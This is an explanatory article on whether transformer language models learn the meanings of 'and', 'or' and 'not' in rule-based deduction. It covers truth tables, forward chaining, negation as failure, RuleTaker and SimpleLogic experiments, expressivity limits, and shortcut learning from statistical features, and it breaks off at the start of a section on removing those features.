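# Do transformer language models learn what "and", "or" and "not" mean in rule-based deduction?

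## What "and", "or" and "not" mean in a rulebook, and what would count as learning them

Rule-based deduction means working out what follows from a set of facts and if-then rules. Computer programs have done it since the 1950s, with the facts and rules written in a formal language. In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) wrote such problems in English and trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to answer true or false. They left open whether a model that answers correctly is "reasoning". It is easier to study the narrower question of whether the model has learned what "and", "or" and "not" mean or relies on cues that usually accompany the right answer. To test this, researchers first have to define the words, and in a set of rules both "or" and "not" can be defined in more than one way.

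### Facts, rules and queries

A rulebook is a set of facts and if-then rules. Research papers often call it a theory, and textbooks a knowledge base. Here is a small one:

- Anna is tall.
- If Anna is tall and kind, she is smart.
- If Anna is tall or kind, she is quiet.
- If Anna is not green, she is blue.

"Anna is tall" is a fact. Each of the other lines is a rule, with a condition (the "if" part) and a conclusion (the "then" part). A query is a statement, such as "Anna is quiet". The model must decide whether it is true from the rulebook alone, not from what tall people are like in the real world. To ensure this, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, drew their adjectives from a fixed list of 150 and combined them at random, so that a word like "happy" carries no information about the answer.

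"And", "or" and "not" are operators that build longer statements out of shorter ones. A truth table gives the truth value of the longer statement for every combination of truth values of the shorter ones. The University of Waterloo's *Semantics of Propositional Logic* gives the standard definitions.

| p | q | p and q | p or q | not p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | false |
| true | false | false | true | false |
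| false | true | false | true | true |
| false | false | false | false | true |

Everyday "or" often suggests "but not both", while the logical operator allows both. "And" and "or" give the same result when both parts are true or both are false, so only problems in which exactly one part is true can test whether a model tells them apart.

Using a truth table requires knowing whether each part of a statement is true or false, but a rulebook seldom settles everything. The rulebook above, for example, doesn't determine whether Anna is kind. So a query's label describes what the rulebook establishes. In ordinary logic, a query is True if it holds in every situation that fits the rulebook, False if it fails in every such situation, and Unknown otherwise. "Anna is smart" is Unknown because Anna being both kind and smart and Anna being neither are both consistent with the rulebook above.

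### Forward chaining by hand

Checking every situation quickly becomes impractical. The fact about Anna's height leaves five adjectives open, which gives 32 combinations to check, and each additional adjective doubles that number. Forward chaining avoids this by applying every rule whose condition the known facts satisfy, adding the conclusions to the known facts, and repeating until nothing new follows.

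At the start, the only known fact is "tall". The rule for "smart" needs both "tall" and "kind", and "kind" is missing, so the rule does not apply. The rule for "quiet" needs only one of the two, so "quiet" is added to the known facts. The rule for "blue" needs "Anna is not green". No fact states this and no rule concludes it, so the rule does not apply yet. A second pass, with "tall" and "quiet" known, adds nothing, so the procedure stops. "Quiet" is True, while "smart" and "blue" are Unknown.

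artint.info's *Propositional Definite Clauses*, part of an online textbook on artificial intelligence, works through a rulebook with longer chains. The facts are d and e. The rules are "if e, then c", "if d and e, then b", "if g and e, then b", "if b and c, then a" and "if a and g, then f". The facts yield c and b, and these together yield a. There the procedure ends, because nothing establishes g and f depends on it. The query a has a reasoning depth of two, since settling it takes two successive rule applications.

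The textbook proves that forward chaining is sound and complete for rules of this form, in which plain statements joined by "and" lead to one plain statement. This means the procedure adds every plain statement that follows from the rulebook and nothing else. It uses each rule at most once, so with suitable indexing the work grows only in proportion to the size of the rulebook. The task is a clean test because every query has one right answer, which a short procedure can find with little computation.

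### Two readings of "not"

The treatment of "blue" depended on a choice between two assumptions for answering queries, which Reiter (1977) distinguished in *On Closed World Data Bases*. Under the open-world assumption, the only answers are those that have a proof. Under the closed-world assumption, failing to find a proof of a statement counts as grounds for its negation. People read airline timetables this way. If the timetable lists no direct flight from Vancouver to Toulouse, they conclude that there is none. Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, studied the corresponding rule of inference, which allows a system to infer "not p" whenever every possible proof of p fails.

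No fact states that Anna is green, and no rule has "green" as its conclusion, so "Anna is green" cannot be proved. "Anna is not green" therefore holds under negation as failure, the last rule applies, and "blue" becomes True.

| Query | Open-world reading | Negation as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Anna is quiet | True | True |
| Anna is smart | Unknown | False |
| Anna is green | Unknown | False |
| Anna is blue | Unknown | True |

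Researchers have trained models on both readings. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020), a system that generates proofs as well as answers, uses one collection of problems with negation as failure and the labels True and False, and another with the open-world reading, which adds the label Unknown. In the open-world problems, a rule can have a negative conclusion, such as "if Anna is quiet, she is not loud". When this rule applies, "Anna is loud" is False because its negation has a proof. The collection with negation as failure has no negative facts or conclusions, since any statement without a proof is already false.

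The two readings of "not" require very different reasoning. In the open-world collection, "not green" is satisfied only where the rulebook states or derives it. A model could treat "not green" as one more adjective, like "ungreen", and still chain correctly. It would need to connect "green" with "not green" only to tell False from Unknown, so success on these problems is rather weak evidence that it has learned negation. Under negation as failure, a model has to check every rule that might produce "green".

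It also lets new information overturn an old conclusion. If someone adds the fact "Anna is green", "blue" changes from True to False. artint.info's *Complete Knowledge Assumption* uses the standard term for such reasoning, non-monotonic. With plain facts and rules and no negation as failure, adding to the rulebook can never remove a conclusion.

The order of steps also begins to matter. Suppose the rulebook also contains "if Anna is quiet, she is green". On the first pass, "green" is not yet known, and a procedure that treated "not green" as true at that point would add "blue". On the next pass, "green" follows from "quiet", so adding "blue" was a mistake. The textbook's version of forward chaining prevents this by adding "not green" only after every rule for "green" has failed.

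Even that precaution fails for some rulebooks. In "if Anna is not green, she is blue" and "if Anna is not blue, she is green", each rule can be applied only after the other is known to fail. Clark and colleagues meant to exclude such loops from their data, but Tafjord and colleagues found that a programming error had let a few ambiguous rulebooks through, and regenerated the problems. Logicians have proposed competing ways to handle these loops, including the stable-model and well-founded semantics.

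Once "not" appears, open-world forward chaining misses some conclusions that truth tables support. For example, suppose a rulebook contains the rule "if Anna is green, she is loud" and the fact "Anna is not loud". By the truth tables, Anna cannot be green, since she would then be loud. But forward chaining only applies rules from condition to conclusion. In *ProofWriter* a statement counts as true only if the rulebook contains it or it follows from a rule whose conditions are satisfied, so the label for "Anna is green" would be Unknown. A model that applied classical logic correctly would answer False and be marked wrong.

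### The two places where "or" can stand

A rule with "or" in its condition can be replaced by two rules without "or". "If Anna is tall or kind, she is quiet" has the same consequences as "if Anna is tall, she is quiet" and "if Anna is kind, she is quiet" together, because both versions rule out the same situations, those in which Anna is tall or kind (or both) but not quiet. A SICS manual for Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of facts and rules, gives a similar example: someone is a parent if they are a mother, and someone is a parent if they are a father. The manual then leaves "or" out of its formal account of the language, since two rules can replace it.

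"Or" in a condition therefore adds no expressive power, though it can save space. A condition such as "(a or b) and (c or d)" unpacks into four rules, and one with ten such pairs unpacks into 1,024. Conversely, any rulebook with two rules for the same conclusion involves a disjunction, even if the word "or" never appears in it. In the textbook's small example, b follows from "d and e" or from "g and e". A model trained on data without the word can still get practice in following alternative routes to a conclusion, but it would have to learn that "or" marks such alternatives.

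In the conclusion of a rule, "or" is another matter. Consider this rulebook:

- Anna is tall.
- If Anna is tall, she is calm or loud.
- If Anna is calm, she is popular.
- If Anna is loud, she is popular.

Anna is certainly popular, yet forward chaining cannot derive this. The condition of the first rule holds, but its conclusion establishes neither "calm" nor "loud" as a fact, and each of the other two rules applies only if one of them is known. The missing step is proof by cases. According to a University of Washington logic text, if S follows from P and also from Q, one can infer S from "P or Q". Here, one has to suppose that Anna is calm, derive "popular", discard the supposition, and then do the same for "loud". With several independent disjunctions the cases multiply, so ten two-way alternatives can produce 1,024 combinations.

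The closed-world assumption makes "Anna is calm" and "Anna is loud" both false, because neither can be proved. This contradicts the rule that she is one or the other.

Rewriting a rule to remove "or" from its conclusion can change what follows from it. Prolog does not permit "or" in a conclusion, and the Naval Postgraduate School's *Rearrangement of the "lightning" rule with "or"s* shows the standard workaround, which is to negate one alternative and make it a condition. "If Anna is tall, she is calm or loud" becomes "if Anna is tall and not calm, she is loud". The two sentences have the same truth table, but they give different results under negation as failure. The original rule doesn't establish whether Anna is calm or loud, while the rewritten rule makes her loud because nothing proves that she is calm. If the programmer had negated "loud" instead, the rule would have made her calm.

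Studies of "disjunction" often test "or" only in the condition of a rule. A high score on such a test shows that a model can treat either alternative as enough to satisfy the condition. It gives no evidence about whether the model can reason by cases, which requires making suppositions, keeping them separate from the known facts, and later dropping them.

### From labels to a standard for "learned"

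A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. In pretraining, developers run the model over large amounts of text and adjust the parameters so that it assigns a higher probability to the correct hidden or next word. In fine-tuning, they adjust the parameters further on a smaller set of examples of one task, with the correct answers attached. Clark and colleagues fine-tuned the model RoBERTa. The input was a rulebook followed by a query, and the output was a single number, which counted as True if it was above zero. Fine-tuning pushes the parameters towards any function that reproduces the correct answers, with no separate signal for whether that function treats "and" as "and".

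High accuracy on problems like those used in training is therefore too low a standard. Zhang and colleagues observe that the correct reasoning function stays the same however the problems are sampled. A model that computes this function should stay accurate when the sampling changes. It should also stay accurate when the wording changes ("tall, kind people are smart") and when operators appear in new combinations, such as "and" together with "not" in one condition after training that showed them only apart. A model has learned an operator, then, if it gives the answer that the definition requires however the problems are sampled or worded and however the operators are combined.

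No person would meet this standard either if we took it literally, since anyone makes mistakes on a long enough rulebook. We should therefore look at where the errors occur. Errors that increase with length but affect all operators equally suggest that the solver loses track. If the errors cluster on problems where only one of two conditions holds, the problem is with "and" or "or".

A shortcut is a way of answering that agrees with the rules of logic on the training data but not on all problems. Suppose that in every training problem Anna is either both tall and kind or neither tall nor kind. A model that treats "and" as "or" will make no mistakes on these problems. Other shortcuts ignore the operators. Zhang and colleagues use the term statistical feature for a countable property of a problem that correlates with its label, such as the number of rules. More rules mean more ways to prove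 a query, so guessing True for long rulebooks beats chance.

A behavioural probe is a set of test problems on which a shortcut and the correct meaning give different answers. The query "Anna is smart" works as one because Anna is tall but nothing shows that she is kind, so a model that reads "and" as "or" will answer True. The probe also needs a problem in which Anna is both tall and kind, because otherwise a model that never accepts a conclusion from a rule with "and" would pass. Researchers also use "probe" to mean a small classifier trained to read a property, such as whether "Anna is quiet" is true, from the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its answer. If this activation probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but only an intervention on them can test whether the model uses it to reach the answer.

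### Could anyone know that a model has the rule?

Any set of test results is finite, so many functions fit it. A condition built from three statements has eight rows in its truth table, which allows 256 operators, and correct answers on six of the rows still leave four candidates. Whole rulebooks allow far more possibilities. The problems of Zhang and colleagues contain up to 30 adjectives and 120 rules, and 30 adjectives alone allow more than a billion sets of facts. A test set can cover only a tiny fraction of these, so how much a test tells us depends on which rival functions it can rule out.

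In *Do Transformers know symbolic rules, and would we know if they did?*, Buder-Gröndahl, Guo and Asokan (2022) examine an inference behind many claims about what transformers know. The inference is that if a rule R describes a task and a model succeeds at the task, the model has internalized R. This is valid only with the added premise that the model would fail without having internalized R. They argue that nobody has the baseline information to support that premise, because nobody knows how well a system without the rule could do. They borrow the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that. Good test scores establish that a model knows how to answer logic problems, but crediting it with knowledge of the rules takes a further argument.

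Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues define a symbolic rule partly as an abstract one, meaning that it refers to no specific inputs. "Map any input to itself" is abstract, even in a system that recognises only a and b, whereas "map a to a and b to b" is tied to its inputs. An abstract rule for "and" would cover any two statements p and q. A model could imitate this rule by other means, such as relying on similarities between words. Language models represent each word as a list of numbers, called a vector or embedding, and words with similar uses tend to have similar vectors. A model trained on "tall and kind" might therefore handle "round and rough" correctly because the vectors are close, without using a general rule. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues see no reliable way to exclude such explanations by looking only at inputs and outputs.

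Their other, architectural criterion is that a symbolic system has a memory and a separate processor that reads from it and writes to it. They connect the two criteria by arguing that if rule and input are entangled throughout a system, it cannot hold the rule in a form independent of the input. Some theorists have concluded that neural networks cannot compute symbolically at all, because their internal states are entangled in this way. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues do not go so far, since a division between memory and processor might emerge during training. They also raise the possibility that a transformer acts as the processor in a larger symbolic system, with its input and output text as the memory. If so, a model that writes out its steps could follow abstract rules that it does not hold internally when it answers immediately.

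Their criticism applies to the inference from a test score to an internal rule, but it is less damaging to claims about behaviour. The standard for "learned" given above requires only that a model give the right answers under new sampling, new wording and new combinations, which depends on the function it computes. A system with no symbolic rule inside it could in principle meet that standard.

Some non-symbolic explanations are easier to refute than others. If a model counts rules, or treats "and" as "or", it should make particular mistakes on particular problems, and an experimenter can look for them. It is harder to refute the open-ended claim that some unspecified associative mechanism accounts for the model's success. Each failed shortcut makes that claim a little less attractive but never disproves it. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues leave the question of internal rules open, and expect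 that answering it will require analyzing the algorithm a model runs as well as experimenting on its outputs.

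## Theory and early test scores: what transformers can represent and what they first achieved

The RuleTaker models of Clark and colleagues answered about 99% of their test queries correctly, a result that covers only particular trained models on one family of problems. Two years later, Zhang and colleagues proved that a transformer with the right parameters can solve a similar class of problems without errors, though training may never reach those parameters.

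### The RuleTaker problems

A computer program generated the problems by randomly drawing up to 16 facts and nine rules for each rulebook, in logical notation. Half of the rulebooks described people with adjectives ("Bob is big"), and the other half also had relations between animals ("the cat chases the dog"). The program used forward chaining to derive everything that followed, chose queries, and turned the result into English with templates such as "If someone is young and round then they are kind". Each collection held 100,000 examples, and no rulebook appeared in both the training and the test portion.

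Each rule had either one condition or two joined by "and". Half of the rulebooks also contained "not", in about a fifth of their statements. When a condition contained "not", the labels followed negation as failure. The word "or" did not occur, so disjunction appeared only implicitly, when two rules led to the same conclusion. The scores are therefore evidence about "and" and "not", but about "or" only in this implicit form.

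True and False were equally common, so guessing would score 50%. Clark and colleagues made five collections, with maximum reasoning depths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5. At depth 0, a model only has to check the list of facts. They trained one model on each collection, then tested all five models on the depth-5 collection. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Maximum depth in training | Test problems from its own collection | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
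|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 34.3 | 20.4 | 10.2 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 99.8 | 36.8 | 23.1 | 11.4 | 12.3 |
| 2 | 99.5 | 98.8 | 71.1 | 43.4 | 37.2 |
| 3 | 99.3 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.8 | 97.6 |
| 5 | 99.2 | 98.4 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.8 |

The most impressive result is that the model trained on chains of up to three steps was still 97.6% accurate on chains of five, so it had not simply learned a procedure that stops after three.

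A perfect score can be misleading. The model trained at depth 0 learned to treat every statement as false unless the rulebook listed it as a fact, which gives the right answer to every query at that depth. At greater depths, most queries concern statements that the rules prove, so the same strategy scored far below chance.

### Deleted sentences, new rulebooks and other networks

Clark and colleagues also took rulebooks without negation and deleted one sentence at a time. If every proof of a true query used the deleted sentence, the model's answer should have changed to False. It did so in 81% of cases. In the other 19%, nearly 3,900 cases, the model still answered True. It may have accepted a rule with "and" when only one of the two conditions held, but the reported totals can't confirm this because they combine deleted facts with deleted rules. Deleting an irrelevant sentence left the answer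 unchanged more than 99% of the time.

They also tested the models on two sets of hand-written rulebooks that did not come from their own generator. The first is a well-known logic puzzle about birds, with the rule "If someone is a bird and not abnormal then they can fly". Arthur is a bird, and nothing shows that Arthur is abnormal, so the right answer to "Arthur can fly" depends on both "and" and negation as failure. The models trained up to depths 1, 2 and 3 answered all 40 queries correctly. This is less evidence than it seems, because the model trained only to look up facts got 32 of them right.

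The second set describes electrical circuits, in four versions of increasing complexity. Most scores were above 90%, but on the largest version, with 4,224 queries, the model with the deepest training scored only 76.7%, while the lookup model scored 91.9%. In almost all their errors, the more deeply trained models accepted the conclusion of a rule whose condition did not hold. Most of these errors involved a sentence pattern that was very rare in the training data, which Clark and colleagues described as a blind spot.

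Accuracy also depended on wording. The same model scored 66.6% on rulebooks that crowdworkers had rewritten in freer English. After training that included such rewritten problems, it scored 98.8% on rewordings it had not seen.

To check whether the results were specific to RoBERTa, Clark and colleagues trained two other networks up to depth 3 and tested them on the deepest collection. BERT, the transformer on which RoBERTa is based, scored 95.3%, against RoBERTa's 98.9%. ESIM, which uses an older design that processes text word by word, scored 79.6%, but it had no pretraining on large amounts of text, so its lower score may not be due to its design. Pretraining did help RoBERTa. Its accuracy after training fell from 99.3% to 83.3% when the researchers consistently replaced each word with a random one, which kept the logical structure but destroyed the grammar.

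Clark and colleagues concluded that transformers can reliably emulate the input and output of a formal reasoner, and described them as limited "soft theorem provers". They based this on accuracy with unseen rulebooks, success on longer chains and results on hand-written problems. The unseen rulebooks and longer chains came from the same generator as the training data and shared its statistical features, so a shortcut that uses those features could also do well on them. The hand-written problems did not have this weakness, but the results on them were uneven.

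### Weights that carry out forward chaining

Zhang and colleagues showed that BERT can represent "and" by choosing its parameters themselves, so an inability to represent "and" would not explain a failure to learn it. Their problems have rules with one to three conditions joined by "and", with no "not" or "or". They proved that a BERT with n layers has parameters that solve every such problem needing at most n − 2 steps. The problems need at most six steps, and the standard small BERT has 12 layers, enough for ten. They also implemented the construction, which solved the problems with 100% accuracy using only a small proportion of the model's parameters.

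A transformer holds a vector for each word or punctuation mark, and each layer updates these vectors in two stages. The first, attention, scores every pair of positions and moves information mainly within the pairs that score high. The second, a small feed-forward network, works on each position separately.

In the construction, the first layer parses the text. It gives each adjective a signature, a random list of numbers that identifies it. It also collects each rule into a single vector with four slots, three for the conditions and one for the conclusion. Each slot contains an adjective's signature and a truth value, which is 1 if the adjective is proved and 0 otherwise. If a rule has fewer than three conditions, the layer fills the empty slots with dummy statements that are always true. A fact becomes a rule whose conditions are all dummies.

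Each of the next layers performs one round of forward chaining. Attention handles the question of whether at least one rule has proved a given condition. For the condition "quiet", the head (one unit of attention) compares the signature of "quiet" with the conclusion of every rule. The score is the match between the signatures plus a quarter of the conclusion's truth value, multiplied by a large constant. The match is 1 for the same adjective and below 0.5 for different ones. If the constant is 40, the scores are:

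- 50 for a rule that concludes "quiet" and has fired
- 40 for a rule that concludes "quiet" and has not fired
- less than 30 for a rule about any other adjective.

Attention converts scores into weights exponentially, so a score ten points higher gets a weight about 22,000 times as large. The head then takes the weighted average of the conclusions' truth values, which follows the truth table for "or" across alternative rules. If one of two rules for "quiet" has fired, nearly all the weight goes to it and the average is close to 1. If both have fired, they share the weight and the average is still 1. If neither has fired, the average is close to 0.

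The method would fail if no rule concluded "quiet", because the weight would go to rules about other adjectives. The first layer prevents this by adding a dummy rule, whose premise is always false, for every condition. Zhang and colleagues guarantee a result between 0.8 and 1 when some rule has proved the condition, and between 0 and 0.2 when none has.

The feed-forward network then checks whether all the conditions hold. It adds up the three values to get a sum s and computes

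10 × [ReLU(s − 2.3) − ReLU(s − 2.4)],

where ReLU leaves a positive number as it is and turns a negative one into 0. Three proved conditions give a sum of at least 2.4, and the result is exactly 1. If one of them is missing, the sum is at most 1 + 1 + 0.2 = 2.2, and the result is 0. The network writes this result into the conclusion slot, where the next layer can use it.

Handling "or" between a rule's conditions would need only a lower threshold. With 0.6 and 0.7 in place of 2.3 and 2.4, the same formula gives 1 when at least one condition is proved.

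| Values of the three conditions | Sum | "And" (2.3 and 2.4) | "Or" (0.6 and 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 2.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.0, 1.0, 0.2 | 2.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8, 0.0, 0.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

In the textbook rulebook from the previous section, d and e yield b and c, which in turn yield a. A transformer would need four layers to solve it. The first parses the text, the second proves b and c, the third proves a, and the fourth reads off the answer.

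The theorem does not cover "not". A network can easily turn a truth value v into 1 − v, but under negation as failure it must first finish applying every rule that could prove the statement being negated, which uses up layers.

### What a fixed number of layers cannot do

The construction needs one layer for each step, but a better one might need fewer. When every rule has a single condition, "if a, then b" and "if b, then c" can be merged into "if a, then c". If a network merges all such pairs at once and repeats this, the number of steps a merged rule can cover doubles each round, so ten rounds are enough for a chain of 1,000 steps.

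This trick breaks down when rules have several conditions. If a needs b and c, and each of these needs two other statements, the merged rule for a has four conditions. A second round of merging could give it 16, a third 256 and a fourth 65,536. If several rules lead to the same conclusion, the number of merged rules also multiplies.

Complexity theorists have made this difficulty precise. Rules like these, with plain conditions joined by "and" and one plain conclusion, are called Horn rules, and deciding whether a query follows from them is P-complete. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length, and a problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can easily be converted to it. Deduction with Horn rules has this property because the rules can describe a circuit. An "and" gate becomes one rule with two conditions,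 and an "or" gate becomes two rules with the same conclusion. Working out what follows from the rules then amounts to running the circuit.

The problem is this hard only when it involves both "and" and "or". If every statement had only one rule, a query would fail exactly when tracing its conditions backwards led to something unprovable or went in a circle. Checking for this is a path search, which parallel computers handle well.

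A problem is easy to parallelise if, with a reasonable number of processors, the time needed to solve it grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input's length (Aaronson, 2026). Aaronson's post, *Bipartite matching is in NC!*, reports a proof that matching people with willing partners is easy to parallelise, which had been an open question since the 1980s. Such surprises are possible, but a similar result for Horn rules would be far more dramatic, because it would mean that every problem in P is easy to parallelise, which most theorists believe is false.

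Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) survey what transformers can compute in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. Under realistic assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰ if it answers immediately. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve with gates for "and", "or", "not" and majority vote. TC⁰ lies inside P, and as of August 2026 no one had proved whether the two are equal. If they differ, as most theorists expect, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer every Horn-rule query immediately, however it was trained.

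According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), a transformer of fixed depth stays within TC⁰ even if its width grows as a power of the input's length, but letting its depth grow slightly probably takes it further. Even rules with a single condition are a problem for fixed depth, because following them means finding a path through a network of links. *Let Me Think!* (2025) gives evidence, again under standard assumptions, that transformers of fixed depth cannot directly tell whether two points in a network are connected.

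These limits concern rulebooks of unlimited size, so they cannot explain mistakes on the problems of Zhang and colleagues, which need at most six steps and which 12 layers are provably enough to solve. They do predict that a model that answers immediately will fail on sufficiently long chains, even if it handles each "and" correctly. Errors that increase with chain length are therefore weak evidence that a model has misunderstood an operator.

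Written-out reasoning relaxes the limit, because everything the model writes becomes part of its input. The model can derive b, write it down, and treat it as a known fact in the next step. Forward chaining uses each rule at most once, so 500 rules require at most 500 such steps. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers that may write a number of words bounded by a power of the input's length can solve exactly the problems in P, which include Horn-rule inference. The theorem uses a simplified form of attention. Transformers remain within TC⁰ if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

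### Whether training finds the weights

All these theorems show that suitable parameters exist. Training starts with other parameters and adjusts them by gradient descent, making many small changes that each reduce the error on some examples. There are fewer results on which parameters this process reaches.

*Minimalist Softmax Attention Provably Learns Constrained Boolean Functions* (2025) shows that a single attention head can represent the "and" or the "or" of the relevant values in a longer list of true-or-false inputs. The head can also learn either function in one step of gradient descent, provided that training reveals which values are relevant. That hint makes learning much easier, but a model trained on rulebooks usually doesn't get it. The model is given only True or False for each query, so it also has to learn which facts and rules the answer depends on.

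Other results concern how many training examples are needed and how long they must be. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) derives a bound on the number of examples needed to learn a short program in C-RASP, a simple language for describing what transformers can compute. The work is purely theoretical. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that there is in general no computable bound on how long training examples must be to guarantee correct answers on all longer ones. With fixed numerical precision, such a bound exists, but it grows exponentially.

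A similar gap exists for written-out reasoning. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) assumed an idealised learner that sees correct written-out solutions up to some length and picks a simple transformer that fits them perfectly. They proved that, with a fixed vocabulary and the usual ways of marking word positions, this learner is guaranteed to extend its solution to longer inputs only if the problem is in TC⁰. A transformer learned this way is therefore not guaranteed to have the extra power that written steps provide in principle.

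Two obstacles are that the model must copy arbitrary pieces of text and must find the latest value of something it has written down several times. Kraus and colleagues overcome both by giving each position a unique label, called a signpost, and having the model record changes in value. If the number of signposts grows with the problem, the idealised learner can learn to perform any computation.

They also trained small six-layer transformers to evaluate formulas built from "and", "or" and "not". Theorists believe that evaluating deeply nested formulas is beyond TC⁰, even though a single "and" over many statements needs only one gate. The models were trained on formulas and written-out solutions up to length 30 and tested on lengths up to 60. They did not generalise to the longer formulas with ordinary written-out steps, but signposts markedly improved their accuracy. Since the network and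 training setup were the same, the difference came from the format of the problems and solutions. A model may therefore fail on long formulas because it loses its place in the text, even when it can apply each operator.

For rulebooks, the constructed BERT allows a direct comparison between what a network can represent and what it learns. Zhang and colleagues trained a BERT of the same size on problems from the same space. It was almost perfectly accurate on new problems sampled the same way, but failed on many sampled differently.

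## Tests that sample the same problems in a different way

A model that has learned to deduce should do about equally well on problems of the same depth and wording, however they were sampled. Zhang and colleagues checked this by training BERT on problems from one sampling method and testing it on problems from another. Both methods can produce every problem in the space and differ only in how often they produce each.

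### Two ways to draw the same problems

This space of problems, called SimpleLogic, is the one the constructed BERT solves. Each rulebook has 5 to 30 adjectives, at least one fact, and up to four rules per adjective. A query without a proof counts as False. In a talk on this work, *AI can learn from data. But can it learn to reason?*, Van den Broeck (2023) puts the number of possible problems at about 10³⁶⁰.

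Sampling these problems uniformly would make a poor training set, because large rulebooks so outnumber small ones that over 99.99% of the sample would have 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues therefore used two methods that first draw the size of the rulebook. Rule-priority sampling (RP) then draws facts, rules and a query at random, and computes the label by forward chaining. Label-priority sampling (LP) instead randomly assigns true or false to each statement, then draws rules consistent with those labels.

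They illustrate this with six statements, A to F. RP might draw the facts B and C and these rules:

- If A and B, then D.
- If B, then E.
- If B and C, then F.

Forward chaining then proves E and F. Nothing proves A, so A and D are False. LP could produce the same problem by choosing the labels first, with B, C, E and F True and A and D False. It then makes B and C facts and samples rules that agree with the labels. "If B, then D" is not allowed, because it would prove D, but "if A and B, then D" is allowed because A is False.

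The full LP procedure arranges the statements in layers. Each true statement above the first layer gets a rule whose conditions are true statements from the layer below, so the statement can be proved. Each false statement gets a rule with false conditions from the layer below. The procedure then adds random rules, leaving out any that would prove a false statement.

As a result, the two methods produce some kinds of problem at very different rates. Random rules soon prove most statements, so RP rarely produces a long rulebook that leaves many unproved. LP produces such rulebooks more often because it leaves out the rules that would prove too much.

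### What happens when the sampler changes

Each method supplied 560,000 problems, 80,000 at each depth from 0 to 6. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent at each depth. LP* is a modified version of LP that gives statements more alternative proofs.

| Depth | Trained on RP, tested on RP | Trained on RP, tested on LP | Trained on LP, tested on LP | Trained on LP, tested on RP | Trained on both, tested on both | Trained on both, tested on LP* |
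|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 99.9 | 98.1 |
| 1 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 66.9 | 99.9 | 97.2 |
| 2 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.9 | 53.0 | 99.8 | 92.5 |
| 3 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 99.9 | 54.2 | 99.4 | 80.3 |
| 4 | 98.3 | 90.4 | 99.7 | 59.5 | 98.8 | 65.8 |
| 5 | 97.5 | 75.0 | 99.7 | 65.6 | 98.1 | 55.6 |
| 6 | 95.5 | 57.3 | 99.0 | 69.2 | 95.6 | 55.2 |

The model trained on RP did well on LP problems up to depth 3, but its accuracy fell to 57.3% at depth 6. The model trained on LP failed on RP problems as early as depth 2, where its accuracy was 53.0%.

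The LP-trained model's accuracy then rose to 69.2% at depth 6, but always answering False would have scored higher. Figures in *Reasoning in Transformers* (Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson, 2024) imply that about 35% of RP queries are False at depth 2 and about 76% at depth 6. The model's accuracy at depth 2 was also lower than it would have been if it had always answered True.

Enström and colleagues also repeated the BERT experiment and found the same pattern. Their RP-trained model scored 50.0% on LP at depth 6, and their LP-trained model scored 64.5% on RP at depth 2. Only the result at depth 1 looks unreliable, because the LP-trained model scored 92.5% on RP in their run, against 66.9% in the original.

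Zhang and colleagues also trained BERT on problems from both samplers, to test whether each sampler merely lacked problems that the other supplied. BERT again scored above 95% at every depth on new problems from the same mixture, but it fell to 55.2% at depth 6 on LP*. Alternative proofs are the implicit "or" of these rulebooks, so BERT might have failed here because it has trouble following several routes to a conclusion. Other statistics changed along with the number of proofs and might also explain the failure, but the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

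### Why the number of rules gives away the answer

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to statistical features, such as the number of rules. In the RP data, about half of the problems with 38 rules are True, compared with 92.7% of those with 80 rules.

This correlation arises because deduction is monotonic, meaning that adding a rule never invalidates an existing proof. In the six-statement example, the facts alone prove two statements. Adding "if B, then E" raises the number to three, and "if B and C, then F" raises it to four. "If A and B, then D" adds nothing at first because A has not been proved. Adding "if E, then A" proves A and therefore D, which brings the total to six. Together, the four rules raise the chance that a randomly chosen query is True from one third to 1.

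The same reasoning applies to facts, but it would not carry over unchanged to rulebooks with negation as failure.

A less obvious feature is the branching factor, the average number of adjectives per fact or rule:

branching factor = (number of facts + total length of the rules) / (number of facts + number of rules)

A rule's length is its number of conditions plus one for its conclusion, and a fact has length 1. The six-statement problem has two facts and rules of length 3, 2 and 3, so its branching factor is (2 + 8) / 5 = 2. Rules with more conditions are harder to satisfy, so a higher branching factor makes a True answer less likely.

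Zhang and colleagues found these correlations in RP, in LP and under uniform sampling. But the exact relation between the number of rules and the label differs between samplers, so a model that learned it from RP will misjudge LP problems. This account fits the results of Enström and colleagues, who trained BART, a transformer that can generate text, to write out a proof before its answer. After training on RP, it wrongly answered True on 21.8% of all LP problems and False on 3.0%.

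These errors could also occur because the model accepts a rule with "and" when only some of its conditions hold, which would also make it answer True too often. Finding out whether the number of rules matters requires removing the correlation from the training data.

### Removing one feature, then several

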